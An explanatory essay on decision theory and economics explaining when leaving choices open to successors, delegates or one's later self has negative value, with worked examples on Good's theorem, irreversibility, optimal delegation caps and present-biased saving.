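# When leaving choices to future decision-makers does more harm than good

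## What option value is, and why extra options are usually thought harmless

Option value is the gain a decision-maker can expect from leaving a choice open instead of settling it now. Economists use the idea to time investments and to decide whether to clear a forest. Outside economics, people cite it to argue for caution about irreversible steps. These uses rest on a common belief that an extra option cannot hurt, since whoever holds it can ignore it. Decision theorists have worked out fairly exactly when that belief is correct. The belief can fail when the person who chooses later has other aims or poor judgment, or when other people react to the choice still being open.

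### Terms and a worked example

The current chooser is the person, group or institution that can now either settle a matter or leave it open. If they leave it open, the choice passes to a successor, who may be the same person a year later, a new government, a later generation or an AI system. The successor picks from a menu, the set of actions available at that point. If the current chooser settles the matter now, what follows is called the default. Option value is how much better the current chooser expects things to go, by their own standards, if the choice is left open than if it is settled now in the best available way. A negative option value is called an option disvalue. Because option value is measured by the current chooser's standards, a result that delights the successor can still count as a loss.

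Suppose a parliament is considering a reform that is equally likely to be worth +10 or -30. It can adopt the reform now, reject it now, or wait until it learns which value is correct and then decide. The delay itself does no harm.

| | Reform turns out well (1/2) | Reform turns out badly (1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | +10 | -30 | -10 |
| Reject now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | +10 | 0 | +5 |

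Rejecting the reform is the best way to settle the matter now, and is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5, because the parliament will adopt the reform if it proves good and drop it otherwise. The option value is the difference, 5.

All of that comes from learning, because a parliament that expected to know no more next year than it knows today would reject the reform then too and gain nothing by waiting. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) argues more generally that delay can beat acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the act itself will become more worthwhile.

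Waiting can be valuable even if the evidence it brings is imperfect. Suppose the parliament expects a study that gives the right verdict four times in five, whether the reform is good or bad. After a favourable verdict the reform is worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the parliament adopts it. After an unfavourable verdict it does not. Favourable verdicts come half the time, so waiting is worth 1. If the study is right only three times in four, the reform is worth 0 after a favourable verdict and the option value disappears. An even less accurate study would not make the option value negative, because a parliament that knows how weak the evidence is would keep rejecting the reform.

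### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, in a note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse, with two probabilities of its winning. One takes account only of the champion jockey who will ride it, and the other takes account of everything the bettor knows. On the theory Ayer was criticising, each correctly states what its evidence supports, so he asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good replied that a rational person can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had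 proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

The proof is short. A person has several acts to choose from, numbered j, and can first make an observation with several possible results, numbered k. Let f(j,k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one act to cover every result, and can expect at most

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

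Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately, and can expect

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k).

For any single result, the best act for that result does at least as well as the act picked in advance. This remains true when we average over all the results, so the expected value of choosing after the observation is at least as high as that of choosing before it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes this as comparing an average of maxima with the maximum of an average. In the table above, the bottom row takes the larger entry from each column, while each of the two rows above it uses one policy for both columns. The two expected values are equal only when a single act is best for every possible result.

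In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the analogy of a government that can either impose one tax regime on all fifty American states or give each state the regime that suits it best. The tailored scheme cannot produce less income overall, because it does at least as well as the uniform one in every state.

The theorem holds only in expectation, so a tip on a horse may still mislead someone into losing money that day. It also covers only free information, meaning information that takes no money, time or missed opportunities to get. Within those limits, it applies directly to option value. When waiting is free and brings evidence, leaving the choice open until the evidence arrives cannot be worse in expectation than deciding now. Adding an option is harmless for a simpler reason, which is that the best of the existing options remains available.

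### Uncertainty about future tastes

Good's chooser is unsure about facts, while the economist David Kreps considered people who are unsure what they will want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), he studied choices among "opportunity sets", which are menus from which a person will later take one thing. On the usual theory of choice, a menu is worth as much as its best item, so a menu with both fish and steak is worth no more than the better of a fish-only menu and a steak-only menu. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be worth more than either.

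A diner who books a table at noon might have such preferences. By evening the diner will crave fish or steak, with equal chances, and will get 10 from the dish craved and 4 from the other. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7 at noon, and so is one that serves only steak. A restaurant with both is worth 10. In general, if pₛ is the probability of having taste s and uₛ(x) is what item x is worth to someone with that taste, the value of a menu A is

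V(A) = Σₛ pₛ maxₓ uₛ(x), with x ranging over the items in A.

This has the same form as Good's formula, with tastes in place of observations. Kreps argued in the opposite direction, from behaviour to explanation. He started with people who never rank a menu below any of its subsets and showed that they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

In the restaurant example, the diner wants something in the evening that they did not yet want at noon. This does no harm because, at noon, they count satisfying whichever craving arrives as a gain. A diner who has started a diet and regards the evening's appetite as a lapse may prefer the restaurant with the shorter menu. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's theory to allow for people who sometimes want to commit themselves.

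In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) proved a counterpart to Good's theorem for people who clarify their own values before acting, showing that under fairly general conditions they should expect to gain from it. The result applies to people who work out more precisely what they already care about, but not to people whose old commitments give way to new ones. Such a change in commitments is the more worrying possibility when decades separate the current chooser from the successor.

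### Decisions that cannot be undone

Environmental economists took up the idea in the 1970s because some losses are permanent. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate article by Claude Henry examined how such permanence affects cost-benefit analysis. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates their reasoning with a forest that a government could turn into farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the standing forest is uncertain, partly because it may hold useful genetic material that nobody has examined. A conventional study compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for ever. It leaves out the option of preserving the forest for now, learning more, and then deciding. Once the analyst includes that option, clearing the forest now has to be better than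 waiting, which is a harder test than being better than permanent preservation.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In one example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected net present value of $600, so under the textbook rule the firm should build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the expected net present value is about $773. The option to wait is therefore worth about $173, even after the loss of a year's sales.

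Economists have used "option value" for several quantities. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that he and Arrow called their concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older one, which depends on people's aversion to risk and can be positive or negative. Fisher also held that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value were formally equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that the two can differ. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to postpone, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures what the chance to postpone adds for someone who could also act at once.

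In the reform example, both values are 5. Suppose adopting the reform immediately would also bring a one-off gain of 20, which the parliament loses by waiting. Adopting now is then worth -10 + 20 = 10, and waiting is still worth 5. The quasi-option value remains 5, because a parliament that did wait would still gain that much from learning. The Dixit-Pindyck value falls to 0, because a sensible parliament would not wait. Option value as defined at the start, the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate act, is 5 - 10 = -5. The OECD chapter uses the same subtraction as its preferred definition of quasi-option value. The negative figure is unsurprising here because waiting forfeits the one-off gain, but it would need explaining if delay itself lost nothing.

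It is uncertain how much these values matter in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value favoured more conservation, but mattered far less than getting the conventional valuations right. It also cites a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which the value respondents placed on waiting a year to learn more was over three quarters of what they would pay to have the option of the clean-up.

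It is also not always obvious which course keeps more options open. A government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending money it cannot recover, but it may also allow warming it cannot reverse. The case for waiting also assumes that information will arrive without anyone acting to get it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they went ahead with it. If a parliament can find out how a reform works only by trying it, waiting will not provide that information.

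### What the results rest on

Costs of delay aside, the harmlessness of options depends on four conditions.

The successor must share the current chooser's aims and act on them. Good's proof uses the same utilities before and after the observation, and assumes that the later choice will be the best one by those utilities. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the second assumption with a "compulsive loser", who draws the right conclusions from the evidence but then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. Such a person does better to choose before looking. The condition is looser for Kreps's diner, whose tastes may change as long as the current chooser is content to see the new ones satisfied.

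The successor must also be calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which looking at the evidence destroys this match. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. The reverse happens at every even position. The viewer is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. The viewer would buy neither without looking, but always buys the losing one after looking. The case is disputable, because a viewer who put most of their confidence on the middle position would bet correctly, and some philosophers deny that evidence can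 work in this way. But if the viewer's confidence does shift as described, the loss follows, and the viewer can foresee it.

The third condition, which holds in Good's proof, is that the later chooser knows everything the earlier one knew, plus the result of the observation. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to forgetfulness and wishful thinking, among other faults. An institution can also lose knowledge when staff leave and nobody remembers why a rule was there.

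The last condition is that nobody else changes their behaviour because the option exists. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the states of the world are the same whether or not the person looks first. London and Mohseni observe that the guarantee fails in games, where one player's conduct can depend on another's, and there even a faultless successor may be worse off with more options. Each case in the following sections violates at least one of these four conditions.

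## How to work out the sign when someone else will choose

If nobody else reacts to an option, it can change the outcome only in the cases where the successor takes it. In every other case the default happens anyway. The value of leaving the choice open is therefore

option value = (chance that the successor departs from the default) × (average gain over the default when they do),

with the gain counted by the current chooser's standards. A chance cannot be negative, so the sign comes from the average gain.

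That average covers only the cases the successor selects. The reform in the example is equally likely to be worth +10 or -30. A well-informed parliament with the same aims adopts it only in the good case, and so gains 10 each time. A parliament that adopted it only in the bad case would lose 30 each time.

Because the rule uses an average, an option can be harmful even if the successor nearly always chooses well. Suppose the successor's choice gains the current chooser 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses them 200 in the remaining case. Leaving the successor the choice is then worth 0.99 - 2 = -1.01.

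The baseline changes when the successor will have some choice regardless and the current chooser can only add options. A new option should then be compared with what the successor would otherwise have picked, which may be worse than anything the current chooser would settle on. For example, an option that does the current chooser 10 units of harm is worth adding if an ill-disposed successor picks it instead of one that does 30.

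### Successors with other aims

Suppose the next parliament will know for certain whether the reform is good or bad. With probability d, a party with exactly opposite aims will control it, and will count the current parliament's loss of 30 as a gain of 30 and its gain of 10 as a loss of 10. A like-minded parliament adopts the reform when it is good, which is worth ½ × 10 = 5 in expectation. An opposed parliament adopts it when it is bad, which is worth ½ × -30 = -15. The option value is

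(1 - d) × 5 + d × (-15) = 5 - 20d,

which is negative once d exceeds 1/4. The current parliament should therefore reject the reform for good, if it can, even when it thinks a like-minded successor more than twice as likely as an opposed one. The threshold is so low because the possible loss is three times the possible gain. With a loss of 10 instead of 30, it would be 1/2.

Exact opposition is an extreme assumption. A successor whose aims are unrelated to the current parliament's might adopt the reform half the time regardless of its merits, and leaving the choice to that successor would be worth -5. If d is the chance of a successor like that, the option value is 5 - 10d, and the threshold rises to 1/2.

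A like-minded parliament and an opposed one both adopt the reform half the time, so the current chooser cannot tell them apart by how often they are likely to overrule today's judgment. Even a well-informed parliament that shared the current chooser's values would overrule it whenever the reform turned out to be good. An argument for restricting a successor's choices therefore has to show more than that the successor will probably do something we would not do today. It has to be about the value gap, which compares the successor's choice with what the current chooser would want given the same information.

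Better information makes a like-minded successor more useful and an opposed one more dangerous. Suppose the next parliament sees a study that it knows is right with probability q, instead of knowing the truth.

| Accuracy of the study (q) | Value if aims are shared | Value if aims are opposed | Chance of opposed aims at which option value reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | -10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | -11 | 0.08 |
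| 0.9 | 3 | -13 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 5 | -15 | 0.25 |

If the study is right four times in five, a one-in-twelve chance that the successor has opposed aims is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. Someone deciding now who expects little new evidence should therefore accept less risk of opposed aims than someone who expects a lot.

Better information for the successor lowers the option value only if d is above 1/2, in which case the current parliament would not leave the choice open anyway. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) reaches a similar result in a model where a principal can either decide directly or delegate to an agent. The principal's payoff from delegating can fall when the agent becomes slightly better informed, but only if the principal was indifferent between delegating and deciding directly to begin with. The principal can therefore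 always decide directly and be no worse off than before.

### Successors with poor judgment

Now let the successor share the current parliament's aims but follow a signal that is right with probability q, adopting the reform whenever the signal is favourable. The reform is good and the signal favourable with probability ½q. It is bad and the signal favourable with probability ½(1 - q). The option value is

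½q × 10 + ½(1 - q) × (-30) = 20q - 15.

A successor who is right 70 per cent of the time does harm on average, since 20 × 0.7 - 15 = -1. The current parliament would do better to reject the reform than to leave the decision to this successor, even if the successor means well and is usually right.

A calibrated successor would keep rejecting the reform despite such a signal, because adopting it after a favourable verdict has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 30 = -2. Ignorance alone therefore cannot make the option value negative. For that to happen, the successor must also be overconfident or have lost information that the current chooser holds.

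The overconfident successor treats the signal as right nine times in ten when it is right seven times in ten. Without the signal, they would have rejected the reform and done no harm. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studied a broad class of such responses to evidence, in which a person first forms the correct probabilities and then distorts them in a fixed way. He proved that, within this class, only undistorted probabilities guarantee both that more information never hurts and that it always helps in some decision.

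The successor who has lost information may be reasoning correctly. Suppose that before today the reform looked 80 per cent likely to be good. The current parliament then ran a pilot of a kind that fails 80 per cent of the time when a reform is bad and 20 per cent when it is good. The pilot failed, which lowered the probability to 50 per cent. Years later the records have gone, and a new parliament starts again from 80 per cent. It sees the signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. After a favourable verdict, it correctly calculates from what it knows that the reform is about 90 per cent likely to be good, and adopts it. After an unfavourable verdict, the figure is about 63 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to justify adoption, so it rejects the reform. It therefore acts as the overconfident successor does, with the same expected loss of 1.

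These two faults call for different remedies. Good records would cure the second parliament, which reasons well, but might do nothing for the first.

Underconfidence is much safer. A successor who starts from the current chooser's probabilities and moves too little on new evidence will miss some good opportunities, but will depart from the default only when the evidence is strong enough to justify it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person could let an agent decide whether to take a bet on rain. The person thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. The agent will report either 60 or 40 per cent, and the person is sure that it will rain if the agent reports 60 and stay dry if it reports 40. The agent will turn down some bets that are certain to win, but the person loses nothing by letting it decide, whatever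 the price of the bet.

Overconfidence does harm only when it changes what the successor does. If the signal is right 80 per cent of the time, a successor who thinks it infallible adopts the reform after the same verdicts as a calibrated one, so the option is worth 1 in both cases. In the model in *Confidence and Organizations* (2026), a principal can find it best to hand a decision to an extremely overconfident agent, but never to an extremely underconfident one whose preferences are biased on average. The principal delegates to use the agent's private information, so an agent who gives that information no weight contributes only the bias.

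It may even help if the successor is less sure than the current chooser. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) examines a principal who picks an agent with the same preferences but possibly different beliefs, when learning takes the agent effort. The best agent agrees with the principal about which possibilities are more likely but is less certain, and so considers more courses of action worth investigating.

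A decision-maker has a reason to restrict a successor only if the successor will treat weak evidence as strong or will no longer know something that is known now. Describing the successor as ignorant is not enough. The decision-maker can be wrong about either fault, and one who overrates their own judgment will tend to see these faults in others.

### Partial agreement

Most successors agree with the current chooser to some degree. To allow for this, let the gain that the option would bring the current chooser vary from case to case, with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. The successor puts their own value on the option, compared with the default, and takes it whenever that value is above zero. Let k be the mean of the successor's valuation divided by its spread, so that a high k describes a successor who is keen on the option in general. Let r be the correlation between the two valuations,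 which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. If the valuations are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the value of giving the successor the option is

m·F(k) + r·s·f(k).

Here f(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and F(k) is the area under the curve to the left of k, which is also the chance that the successor takes the option.

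The formula can be derived from the successor's valuation, z, measured in spreads above or below its mean. The successor takes the option when z is greater than -k. Given z, the current chooser's expected gain is m + r·s·z. Summing this over all values of z above -k gives m·F(k) + r·s·f(k). The first term is what the current chooser would get if the successor took the option just as often but without regard to its merits. The second is the benefit of the successor selecting better cases than random selection would give.

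If m is negative, the current chooser would rule the option out if they decided now. Ruling it out is worth 0, so the formula's result is the option value. If m is positive, they would take the option, so the option value is the formula's result minus m.

If an option is somewhat bad on average (m = -0.5, s = 1) and the successor takes it half the time (k = 0), the formula becomes -0.25 + 0.399r, which changes from negative to positive at r of about 0.63. A successor whose valuations correlate at 0.5 with the current chooser's therefore does harm on average, even though most people would call that substantial agreement.

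How much agreement the current chooser needs depends heavily on how keen the successor is:

| Successor's keenness (k) | How often they take the option | Correlation needed for a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 16% | 0.33 |
| -0.5 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 84% | no correlation is enough |

The bottom row describes a successor who ranks every case as the current chooser does but sets the bar for action too low. This successor will go ahead in most of the bad cases as well as the good ones, and agreement about which cases are better does not prevent this.

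A low correlation can come from different aims or from poor information. If the cause is poor information, calibration again removes the danger. A successor who shares the current chooser's aims and knows that their own evidence is weak will require a more favourable signal before taking the option. Their estimates of the gain stay close to the average, with a spread of only r·s, so k falls to m/(r·s). With r = 0.4 and the same m and s, k is -1.25. This successor takes the option about 11 per cent of the time, and the option value is about +0.02. With the same weak evidence and k = 0, the option value is -0.09.

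Assuming a normal distribution is convenient, but it can mislead when the worst outcomes are rare and extreme. A correlation estimated from everyday decisions may be high even though agreement breaks down in the few cases that account for most of the loss.

Suppose next that the option becomes easier to take, perhaps because the technology behind it gets cheaper. More power for later decision-makers is usually a reason to wait for them, but a successor who finds the option easier to take will take it in more doubtful cases, which raises k. With r = 0.8, m = -0.5 and s = 1, raising k from 0 to 0.5 lowers the option value from about +0.07 to about -0.06, even if no one's aims or knowledge change. If the value is already negative, making the successor more likely to succeed once they try also increases the expected harm. Easier access can therefore be a reason to settle the matter now if the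 current chooser expects the outcome to be bad and can secure the better alternative.

### Refining values and losing them

A successor's aims may differ from the current chooser's because the successor has thought harder about the same commitments. London and Mohseni's theorem covers this kind of change. They illustrate it with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first, each sees a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. After some thought, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing the orange suits both of them and another suits neither. If they commit to sharing before they realise this, they could end up with either division, whereas if they realise it first, they can choose the better one.

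London and Mohseni proved that such reflection has a strictly positive expected value under certain assumptions. The value a person now assigns to an act must equal the average of the values they expect to assign to it after reflection (the refinement reflection principle). The person must also be unsure how the reflection will come out, and the decision to reflect must not itself be evidence about anything else. The basic theorem assumes that reflecting involves no loss. If each round involves a fixed loss and brings a smaller gain than the round before, the person should continue until the expected gain from another round falls below that loss.

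The reflection principle excludes many cases of value drift. People who expect to care less about strangers in twenty years do not satisfy it, because they can already predict the direction of the change. If they thought the later view was better founded, they could adopt it today.

An unpredictable change can satisfy the same equation and still be drift. Suppose someone values course A at 6 and course B at 5, and expects that later they will value A at either 8 or 4, with equal chances, and B still at 5. The average for A is 6, as the principle requires. They will choose A if its value rises and B if it falls. If the later figures more accurately reflect what the person cared about all along, waiting is worth (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, compared with 6 for choosing A now. But if the figures change only because the person's tastes have drifted, the current self still values the two courses at 6 and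 5, so waiting is worth (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5.

The same behaviour produces a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 0.5, depending on whether the current self accepts the later valuations as corrections. London and Mohseni measure the gain by the valuations held after reflection, so their result covers corrections but not changes of commitment. A correction normally comes with a reason that the earlier self would have found persuasive. Someone reconsidering a decision over a weekend can use that test. It is much harder to apply to a successor who is not yet born, and people who want to restrict such a successor can easily call every expected disagreement "drift".

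### Restricting the choice instead of removing it

So far the current chooser could only settle the matter or hand it over completely. Economists have studied the options in between since Bengt Holmström's work in 1977. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) developed the theory for a decision-maker who cannot use payments to influence a better-informed party. In *Optimal delegation*, the decision-maker chooses a set of permitted actions and the informed party picks one of them.

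*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the standard results in a convenient form. In its running example, a company's headquarters has to set the capacity of a new product line. A regional manager will know local conditions but wants a larger division than headquarters does. The right capacity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the capacity chosen and the right one. The manager aims too high by a fixed amount b.

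If headquarters decides now, its best choice is the midpoint, and its expected loss is 1/12. If it gives the manager full discretion, the manager always overshoots by b, and the loss is b². Full discretion is therefore worse than deciding now when b is greater than about 0.29. Headquarters can also let the manager choose any capacity up to a ceiling of 1 - b, which makes the expected loss b² - (4/3)b³.

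| Manager's bias (b) | Decide now | Full discretion | Discretion capped at 1 - b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.35, leaving the choice entirely open has an option value of about -0.039. Capping the choice at 0.65 raises that value to about +0.018, so leaving it open becomes useful rather than harmful.

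When the right capacity is below 0.3, the manager picks a figure 0.35 too high, and the cap does not bind. When the right capacity is above 0.3, the manager wants more than 0.65 and has to stop there. The midpoint of the range from 0.3 to 1 is 0.65, so the capped choice is what headquarters would have picked if it had known only that the right capacity was above 0.3. Headquarters still learns something useful from the manager's choices, and the cap keeps the manager's bias from affecting the outcome in the cases where it would do most damage.

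Jain and Roy also explain why no other list of permitted actions does better than a single ceiling if headquarters doesn't randomise. The manager always picks the permitted action closest to their own ideal. Whenever that action is at or above the manager's ideal, headquarters loses at least b². It can lose less only by holding the manager below their ideal in some cases, and a single ceiling does this most efficiently. When b is small, the ceiling binds only at the top of the range. Once b reaches 1/2, the manager's information is worth nothing to headquarters, which may as well decide alone.

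Headquarters might instead keep the decision and ask the manager for advice. This requires the current chooser to be present when the information arrives, which is impossible if the successor belongs to a later generation. Even when it is possible, the manager has a reason to exaggerate, and headquarters will discount what it hears. At b = 0.2, Jain and Roy's formulas imply that the manager can credibly report only whether conditions fall in the bottom tenth of the range. The expected loss is then 0.061, compared with 0.040 under full discretion. When b is above 1/4, the manager can convey nothing credible. In one of their examples, where the size of the conflict is uncertain, the power to commit to a cap reduces the loss by about 72 per cent compared with the best use of advice.

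The current chooser will rarely know b precisely, but the cap tolerates fairly large errors. Suppose headquarters sets the ceiling at 0.65 in the belief that b is 0.35. If b is really 0.1, the loss is 0.020, twice the loss from full discretion but a quarter of the loss from deciding now. The cap remains better than deciding now until b reaches about 0.44. At b = 0.5 the loss is 0.093, slightly more than from deciding now but far less than the 0.250 from full discretion. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* supports simple caps more generally. A principal who does not know an agent's preferences does better to set one cap for everyone than to offer a choice of terms that would reveal those preferences, provided the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, meaning that large errors do disproportionate harm.

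These results depend on the bias being roughly constant and in a known direction. If the successor aims too low, a floor, such as a minimum rate of saving, takes the place of a cap. *Random Cap* (2026) considers a principal without reliable probabilities for the circumstances the agent will face, and finds that the best protection is a cap drawn at random. This result assumes squared losses and a constant bias. If the bias varies with circumstances, the principal may need to randomise over a lower bound as well as an upper one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a bias that grows or shrinks steadily with the state of the world, and finds that a random cap is still best if the disagreement at the lowest state is small enough. Otherwise, the best rule allows a default action and a randomly drawn interval, and bans the actions between them.

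Alonso and Matouschek's conditions support the same conclusion. They show that permitting a single unbroken interval of actions is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned, which leaves open what to do about a successor whose preferences differ more.

The current chooser cannot put a ceiling on a yes-or-no decision, but can attach a condition to one of the answers. In the reform example, suppose the next parliament will know for certain whether the reform is good, but the current parliament allows it to adopt the reform only if an independent study, which is right four times in five, is favourable. A like-minded successor then adopts a good reform only 80 per cent of the time, which reduces the gain from 5 to 4. An opposed successor can adopt a bad reform only when the study is wrong, which reduces the loss from 15 to 3. If d is the chance of an opposed successor, the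 option value is 4(1 - d) - 3d = 4 - 7d, which is positive when d is below 4/7. The condition is better than unrestricted choice when d is above 1/13.

Both devices work only if the successor cannot remove them. A parliament that can repeal the condition by the same vote that adopts the reform still has full discretion. The restriction must also leave the successor with a reason to find out the facts. The delegation model assumes that the manager will know local conditions regardless. If learning them takes effort, a manager limited to a narrow range of choices may not bother, and headquarters will lose some of the information that was its reason for delegating.

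## A person who expects their later self to choose badly

Anyone who makes a plan leaves it to a future decision-maker to carry out, even if that is the same person a few months later. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) asked bank clients in the Philippines whether they would rather have 200 pesos today or 300 pesos in a month. Ten to fifteen minutes later, they asked the clients to choose between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 per cent of the clients were more patient in the second choice than in the first.

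Economists call this pattern present bias. In the standard model, a person multiplies the value of anything in the future by a fraction, β. Suppose β is 0.6. In January, 200 pesos in July count as 120 and 300 pesos in August count as 180, so the person plans to wait for August. When July comes, the 200 pesos are immediate and count in full, while the 300 still count as 180. The person takes the 200, although they have learned nothing since January. By January's standards, leaving the choice open reduces the value from 180 to 120, an option value of -60.

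In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) credit the economist Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s with the first formal models in which such a person values commitment. Someone who foresees choosing badly in July will want to give up the July payment in advance, even at some cost, while someone who doesn't foresee it will leave the choice open and think this harmless.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave another reason for preferring a smaller menu in 2001. In their theory a tempting option does harm even if the person resists it, because resisting takes effort. Let u(x) be the worth of item x to the earlier self, and v(x) the strength of its pull when the time comes. The value of a menu A is

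maxₓ [u(x) + v(x)] - maxᵧ v(y), with x and y ranging over the items in A.

The person picks the item with the highest total of value u and pull v. The effort of resisting is the strongest pull on the menu minus the pull of the item picked. Suppose a dieter gives salad a value of 10 and no pull, and cake a value of 4 and a pull of 5. With both on the menu, the dieter eats the salad, because its total is 10 and the cake's is 9. That menu is worth 10 - 5 = 5, the value of the salad minus the effort of resisting the cake, while a menu with salad alone is worth 10. If the cake had a pull of 8, its total would be 12, so the dieter would eat it without resisting and the menu would be worth 4.

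Option value therefore depends on what happens when the successor follows the default, as well as when they depart from it. A dieter who eats the salad as planned is still worse off than if the cake had not been available.

### Temptation mixed with genuine need

Amador and colleagues studied a person who expects their later self to face temptation but also to know something useful, such as that the roof leaks. Removing every later choice would be best if temptation were the only problem, but it would also keep the later self from acting on that knowledge. The earlier self cannot write a rule that refers directly to what only the later self will observe, and can only decide which combinations of spending and saving to permit.

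Suppose a person has 100 to divide between spending now, c, and saving for retirement, k. The need for money now, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The earlier self wants to maximise θ·ln(c) + ln(k), while the later self will maximise θ·ln(c) + β·ln(k). The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. If the earlier self has to fix the division in advance, the best choice is 50 each. The table shows gains and losses relative to that even split, as a percentage of the 100.

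| β | Full freedom | Best minimum saving | Freedom above that minimum | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.0 | 42 | +1.0 | 27% |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | 44 | +0.7 | 50% |
| 0.7 | -0.5 | 46 | +0.4 | 69% |
| 0.6 | -2.0 | 48 | +0.1 | 86% |
| 0.5 | -4.6 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Full freedom becomes harmful somewhere between β = 0.8 and β = 0.7. Freedom above a minimum remains useful until β falls to 0.5, when the benefit of the later self knowing the need no longer outweighs the harm from temptation.

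A later self with need θ behaves like an unbiased person with need θ/β. At β = 0.7, a later self whose need is above 1.05 acts like someone whose need is above 1.5, which is higher than any real need can be. Every later self in that range would choose to spend more than even the greatest possible need could justify, so the earlier self does better to hold them all to the same amount.

The best cut-off is lower still, at about 0.81. Needs above it average 1.15, and an unbiased person with that need would save 46, which is the minimum in the table. Headquarters used the same reasoning to set its ceiling on the regional manager.

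Amador and colleagues proved that a minimum level of saving is the best commitment on its own exactly when larger needs do not become rare too quickly. Otherwise, the earlier self does better by also forbidding some middle range of spending. People who would have chosen an amount inside that range then move to one edge of it. Those who move down save more, which the earlier self welcomes, and those who move up save less. If small needs are much more common than slightly larger ones, more people move down than up, and forbidding the range helps. At β = 0.7, the condition for using a minimum alone is that a need 1 per cent larger is never more than about 4.3 per cent less likely, over the range where the minimum does not bind. An even spread of needs easily satisfies this condition.

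The 2006 paper also wrongly claimed that the neediest people should never have to waste money, and that nobody should when there are only two levels of need. Ambrus and Egorov showed in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (2013) that both claims can fail. Their earlier working paper, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012), traces the mistake to an unstated assumption that the person withdraws something in every period, whatever happens.

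Suppose someone has 100 pesos in an account. Seven times in eight their need is ordinary, and a peso now is worth 0.8 of a peso later. One time in eight there is an emergency, and a peso now is worth 2.4 pesos later. With β = 0.5, the later self values a later peso at 0.5, and so always withdraws as much as the rules allow. Since a peso now is worth 1 on average, every rule that limits withdrawals without wasting money is worth 100. Suppose instead that the later self can withdraw everything at any time, but loses 40 per cent of it. With an ordinary need, 60 pesos now count as 48 and 100 later count as 50, so the later self waits. In an emergency the 60 pesos are worth 144, and the later self takes them. The account is then worth 7/8 × 100 + 1/8 × 144 = 105.5. The account is worth more because the penalty leads the later self to withdraw only in emergencies, which a minimum balance cannot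 do here.

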